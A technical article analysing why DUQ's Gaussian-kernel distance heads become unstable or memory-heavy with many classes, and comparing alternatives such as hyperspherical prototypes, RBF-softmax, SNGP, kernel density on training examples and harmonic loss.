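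$$N = \frac{B}{C}\cdot\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

| Classes | Batch size | Momentum γ | Batches without a given class | Effective examples per centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 128 | 0.999 | almost none | 25,600 |
| 100 | 128 | 0.999 | 28% | 2,560 |
| 100 | 128 | 0.99 | 28% | 255 |
| 1000 | 256 | 0.999 | 77% | 512 |

Sampling noise in the centroid increases the average squared distance of a class's examples by a fraction of about $1/N$. With 100 classes, the increase is 0.04% at $\gamma = 0.999$ and 0.4% at $\gamma = 0.99$, which could hardly stop a network from training.

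The segmentation experiment is also hard to reconcile with noisy centroids. Each batch held only four images, but at 400 by 640 pixels each, they contained about a million labelled pixels. Neighbouring pixels are nearly identical, and a rare class may be absent from all four images, but the centroids for road and sky should still be based on many examples.

### How far the centroids lag behind

A moving average with $\gamma = 0.999$ reflects roughly the last 1000 batches, or 2.6 passes through CIFAR-100. If the mean of a class moves by $\delta$ per batch, the centroid trails it by about $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $1000\,\delta$. With 100 classes, this lag exceeds the sampling noise when the class mean moves by more than 0.8% of the class's own spread per pass. Early in training it surely moves faster than that. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.99 cuts the lag to a tenth and only triples the noise,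 so if the centroids seem to be causing instability, a faster average is probably a better thing to try than a slower one.

Lag lasts the same number of batches on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so it doesn't alone explain why DUQ trains on the first and fails on the second. However, one setting in van Amersfoort's code makes the lag worse with more classes. The code starts each centroid's running count at 12 or 13, which suits ten classes in batches of 128. With 100 classes, the average count per batch is 1.28, so the random starting position has about ten times too much weight. The observed features then need about 2,400 batches, or six passes through the training data, to match the starting position's weight, compared with about 700 batches if the count is set correctly.

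Even this need not be fatal. A centroid that hardly moves acts like a randomly placed anchor, and networks can learn to hit anchors.

### One pull and many pushes

DUQ's loss pulls each example towards one centroid and pushes it away from the $C-1$ others. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the pull has strength 50 at any distance, and each push has strength $50K/(1-K)$, where $K$ is the kernel value of the wrong class. If an input has the same kernel value for every class before training, the combined pushes outweigh the pull whenever $K$ is above $1/C$.

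| Classes | Pull | All pushes together at $K = 0.5$ | Mean squared distance at which they balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 450 | 0.046 |
| 100 | 50 | 4,950 | 0.092 |
| 1000 | 50 | 49,950 | 0.138 |

When a network's features start close to the centroids, the size of its first update therefore grows with the number of classes. Softmax avoids this because the total push away from the wrong classes always equals the pull toward the correct one. In DUQ, a learning rate that worked for ten classes could move the features so far from the centroids in the first few steps that the kernel value rounds to zero and the correct centroid stops pulling.

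If the features start farther out, the pushes are harmless. At a mean squared distance of 0.2, all 999 pushes in a 1000-class network add up to about 2, against a pull of 50. So the loss can work with a large number of classes, but only if the starting positions, length scale and learning rate suit each other. This is consistent with *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, which reports that DUQ needed a careful balance of length scale, momentum and learning rate.

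### When the gradient penalty becomes too strong

Depending on the implementation, the penalty can also grow relative to the classification loss as classes are added. DUQ's loss is a sum over classes, but standard software averages over classes by default, which divides the classification loss by $C$ and leaves the penalty unchanged.

When every kernel value is $1/C$, the summed loss is close to $\log C + 1$. If small changes to the input don't affect the network's output, the full penalty $\lambda$ is added to the loss. Van Amersfoort and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

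| Classes | Summed loss | Averaged loss | Penalty of 0.5 relative to averaged loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.25 | 0.325 | 1.5 times |
| 100 | 5.60 | 0.056 | 9 times |
| 1000 | 7.91 | 0.008 | 63 times |

With an averaged loss, a penalty weight copied from CIFAR-10 would make the penalty dominate early training on CIFAR-100, and even more so on ImageNet. The penalty is therefore a plausible cause of instability in implementations that average the loss. It would be a minor term if the loss were summed.

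The penalty is a less likely cause of DUQ's failure in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*. On MNIST, the researchers searched many penalty weights, including zero, and zero worked best. They also used zero for CIFAR-10. If they did the same for CIFAR-100, DUQ failed there even without a penalty, and the two teams ran into different problems.

### Gaussian units without class points

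The Gaussian kernel itself may also cause instability, because its gradient vanishes far from its centre. Schliebitz, Tapken and Atzmueller (2026), in *Radial Basis Function Networks as Projection Heads in Self-Supervised Learning*, used Gaussian units in networks that learn from unlabelled images. These networks have a projection head, a small part after the feature extractor that engineers usually discard after training. The researchers replaced it with layers of radial units whose centres were learned by gradient descent and did not represent classes.

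They then trained a linear classifier on the extractor's features. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best runs with radial heads averaged 92% accuracy over five training methods, and the best runs with ordinary heads averaged 90%. On 50 classes from another collection, the averages were 54% with radial heads and 55% with ordinary heads.

This comparison favours the radial heads, because Schliebitz and colleagues picked the best radial results from 216 runs per dataset and the best ordinary results from only nine. Every extractor also started from weights trained on ImageNet, so the experiment hardly tests learning from scratch. Still, the results make it less likely that Gaussian units are inherently untrainable in a large network. The researchers advise against two other radial functions, the multiquadric $\sqrt{1+(\varepsilon r)^2}$ and its inverse, where $r$ is the distance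 to the centre and $\varepsilon$ sets the scale. These functions sometimes made the whole model collapse.

### The runs that worked

*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* first got DUQ to train on top of a pretrained feature extractor and, after more tuning, also trained the whole network end to end. The table gives AUROC values for both versions and for other methods from the same experiments. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-O contains photographs of classes that ImageNet lacks.

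| Method | CIFAR-100 against house numbers | ImageNet against ImageNet-R | ImageNet against ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.811 ± 0.016 | 0.836 | 0.291 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.829 ± 0.009 | 0.844 | 0.519 |
| DUQ on a pretrained extractor | 0.836 ± 0.040 | 0.574 | 0.673 |
| DUQ trained end to end | 0.887 ± 0.063 | 0.733 | 0.714 |
| SNGP | 0.862 ± 0.074 | 0.850 | 0.758 |
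| Feature density (Mukhoti and colleagues) | 0.896 ± 0.016 | 0.801 | 0.741 |
| Kernels on training examples | 0.897 ± 0.016 | 0.995 | 0.824 |

On CIFAR-100, DUQ scored 0.076 higher than softmax entropy, but its score varied four times as much between runs as softmax's did. With three runs per method, the lead is only about twice the standard error, which is weak evidence that DUQ is better.

The ImageNet results are harder to interpret. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O from images that a ResNet-50 labelled with high confidence, so a softmax score was bound to do badly on that dataset. On ImageNet-R, DUQ did worse than softmax entropy. It is also debatable whether a classifier should reject an ImageNet-R image such as a drawing of a dog if "dog" is one of its classes. The paper gives two values for feature density on ImageNet-R, 0.801 in its main comparison and 0.742 in the appendix,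 so small differences in these columns mean little.

These tables measure only detection. They omit DUQ's classification accuracy, which would be the most useful result for a network that had failed to converge.

These runs also don't show why DUQ had failed. The researchers changed the constraint, used a pretrained extractor and retuned several settings, and any of these could have made the difference. A pretrained extractor should reduce the centroids' lag behind the features, because its features change less during training. But a new head cannot undo any feature collapse from the softmax training, which may be why DUQ was close to chance on ImageNet-R until the researchers trained the whole network.

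Spectral normalization probably improved stability more than detection. For the feature density method, it raised the CIFAR-100 score only from 0.887 to 0.896.

### The memory of one matrix per class

DUQ's memory problem needs no experiment to explain. A ResNet-50 produces 2048 features. If each class has a matrix that turns them into 512 numbers, as in van Amersfoort's code, then 1000 classes need

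$$1000 \times 512 \times 2048 \approx 1.05 \text{ billion}$$

weights, compared with about 2 million for a linear head. The rest of the network has about 25 million. At four bytes each, the matrices take 4.2 gigabytes. Their gradients take as much again, and so does the running average of gradients that most optimisers keep, for a total of 12.6 gigabytes. The graphics cards used for *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* have 11.

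The computation for each image also grows. Applying all the matrices takes about a billion multiplications, compared with about four billion for the whole ResNet-50.

For CIFAR-100, the same head would have 105 million weights. These would fit in a GPU's memory, but each class would have a million weights of its own and only 500 training images to learn them from. The CIFAR-10 extractors in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* produced only 100 features, which would shrink the matrices twentyfold, so memory is unlikely to explain the failure on CIFAR-100 in that paper.

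Shrinking the centroids is the easiest way to reduce the number of weights. With ten numbers per centroid instead of 512, 1000 classes need about 20 million weights, but each class's kernel value then no longer depends on 2038 of the 2048 feature directions.

### Sharing one space

A single matrix shared by all classes needs about a million weights, and the centroids add half a million numbers. Convolutional prototype learning uses this arrangement and handled 3755 classes of Chinese characters, so a large number of classes is not an obstacle to distance heads in general. It also started its prototypes at the class means and trained them with a softmax over distances, which avoids both the random starts and the growing pushes.

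The drawback is that each class no longer has a separate space, so an image halfway between two well-separated classes looks unfamiliar. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, so a user would see many such images.

Fixing the class points removes noise and lag. Class anchor clustering fixes them with one output per class, which keeps all anchors equally far apart but needs 1000 outputs for 1000 classes.

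Pascal Mettes and colleagues found a more compact arrangement in 2019, called hyperspherical prototypes. Before training, they spread the class points over a sphere so that the closest pairs are as far apart as possible. Training then minimises

$$(1-\cos\theta)^2$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between an image's features and the point for its class. There are no pushes, because the class points are already apart. High dimensions leave plenty of room. Even if one placed 1000 points at random in 100 dimensions, the closest two would typically be a little over 60° apart, and the optimised arrangement does better.

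A drawback of this loss for rejection is that it leaves looser clusters than a squared distance would. Its slope, $2(1-\cos\theta)\sin\theta$, falls from 0.87 at 60° to 0.005 at 10°, so training almost stops moving examples once they are near their class point. Angles also ignore the length of the feature vector, which may be short for an image that the network hardly responds to. Mettes and colleagues tested up to 200 classes. Their fixed points don't encode which classes resemble each other, so the extractor has to move terriers as far from spaniels as from trucks.

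### RBF-softmax

Xiao Zhang and colleagues kept the Gaussian kernel in 2020 but passed its values through a softmax. In their RBF-softmax, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{sK_k}}{\sum_j e^{sK_j}}, \qquad K_k = e^{-\|f-w_k\|^2/\gamma}$$

Here $w_k$ is a learned prototype, $\gamma$ now sets the width of the kernel, and $s$ is a fixed scale. The largest training dataset was the size of ImageNet.

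A feature vector far from every prototype gets a probability of $1/C$ for each of the $C$ classes, as in Hein and colleagues' theorem about RBF networks, so a threshold on the top probability can reject it.

The scale has to grow with the number of classes. An example exactly on its prototype and far from the others gets

$$p_y = \frac{e^s}{e^s + C - 1}$$

| Scale $s$ | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1000 classes |
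|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.996 | 0.96 |
| 15 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | 0.9997 |

With a scale of $s = 5$ and 1000 classes, even a perfect example gets a probability of 0.13, and training cannot raise it. Increasing the scale is an easy fix.

Vanishing gradients are harder to deal with. DUQ takes the logarithm of the kernel value, so the gradient of its loss with respect to squared distance is the same at any distance. In RBF-softmax, with 1000 classes and $s = 15$, that gradient is about 6,500 times smaller at a squared distance of $10\gamma$ than at $\gamma$. The kernel must therefore be wide enough to give useful gradients at the features' initial distances from their prototypes, a difficulty that Gaussian output units have long had.

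### Gaussian process heads

SNGP has become the usual way to avoid DUQ's training problems. Its output layer computes many fixed, random cosines of the features and applies an ordinary linear layer to them. The cosines are chosen so that the inner product of two inputs' cosines approximates a Gaussian kernel between their features. Training updates only the linear layer and the feature extractor, using the usual softmax loss, so there are no centroids to maintain. With 1024 cosines and 1000 classes, the linear layer has about a million weights. The output layer also uses a covariance matrix of about the same size to compute the variance, which rises with distance from the training data.

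*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* successfully trained this layer on both tasks where DUQ had failed. On CIFAR-100, the layer matched softmax in accuracy (61.1% against 61.0%) and was better at detecting its own errors on damaged images, with an AUROC of 0.788 against 0.762. On damaged street scenes, the AUROCs were 0.833 and 0.815. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* also ran the layer on ImageNet, with and without spectral normalization.

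SNGP trained stably, but its ability to reject unfamiliar inputs varied between runs. Its AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-100 from house numbers had a standard deviation of 0.112 over five runs in the first of those papers and 0.074 over three runs in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*. In the second paper, SNGP's AUROC on smooth noise images was 0.609, worse than softmax entropy's 0.778.

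A user also loses the class prototypes. The variance measures an input's distance from the training data as a whole, so it cannot be used to tell which class the input nearly matched.

### Kernels on the training examples

The last row of the earlier table belongs to the method that *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* itself proposes. It avoids training a distance head at all. After training an ordinary softmax network, it places a Gaussian kernel on the features of every training image and estimates the class probabilities as

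$$\hat p_k(x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} \kappa\big(f(x)-f(x_i)\big)}{\sum_i \kappa\big(f(x)-f(x_i)\big)}$$

This is a normalised radial basis function network with one centre per training image. The division removes the distance, but the method keeps the sum in the denominator as an estimate of the density $\hat p(x)$ and scores unfamiliarity by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\max_k \hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{\hat p(x)}}$$

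up to a constant. The score rises as the density falls. (On CIFAR-100 the researchers got better results by estimating the density with one Gaussian per class.)

Only near neighbours contribute noticeably to the sums, and about 20 of them gave nearly the best results on ImageNet. Fitting took 28 minutes, compared with 49 hours to train the network, and the method added 9% to the time for each prediction. If each of the 1.28 million training images keeps its 1000 class scores as features, the store holds 1.28 billion numbers, more than DUQ's matrices. These numbers can be kept in ordinary memory because they don't require gradients.

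The formula fails when all the neighbours of a remote input have the same label, because $\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)$ is then zero for every class and the score is zero however low the density. The good results on ImageNet suggest that this seldom happens with 1000 classes, or that the code guards against it. The AUROC of 0.995 on ImageNet-R still needs independent replication, since no other method in the comparison exceeded 0.86.

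### Harmonic loss in language models

The trained distance heads with the most class points are in language models, which choose the next word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary. In 2025, David Baek and colleagues used harmonic loss to train a network the size of the smallest GPT-2, about 125 million parameters. Each of the roughly 50,000 vocabulary entries has a point $w_k$, and its probability $p_k$ is the inverse power $\|f-w_k\|^{-n}$ divided by the total over all entries. The loss, $-\log p_y$ for the correct entry $y$, reaches zero when the features $f$ land exactly on the correct point, whereas a linear softmax head can always lower its loss further by increasing the size of its weights.

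With so many classes, the exponent $n$ has to be large. Suppose the features are at distance 1 from every wrong point. For the correct entry to get a probability of one half, its distance must be

$$d = (C-1)^{-1/n}$$

With ten classes and $n = 2$, the required distance is 0.33. With GPT-2's 50,257 vocabulary entries, it is 0.0045, so an input would have to lie almost exactly on the prototype. Baek and colleagues set $n$ near the square root of the number of features. For GPT-2's 768 features, $n$ is about 28, which raises the required distance to 0.68.

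They wanted models whose internal representations people can interpret, and they did not test rejection. The formula could support rejection, since the probabilities become equal far from all the points. Even with $n = 28$, a point that is 1% closer than all the others gets only 1.32 times the probability of each other point. But GPT-2 rescales its features to a nearly constant length just before the output layer. If the model keeps that step, no input can produce features far from all the points, and a low top probability more likely means that several words would fit.
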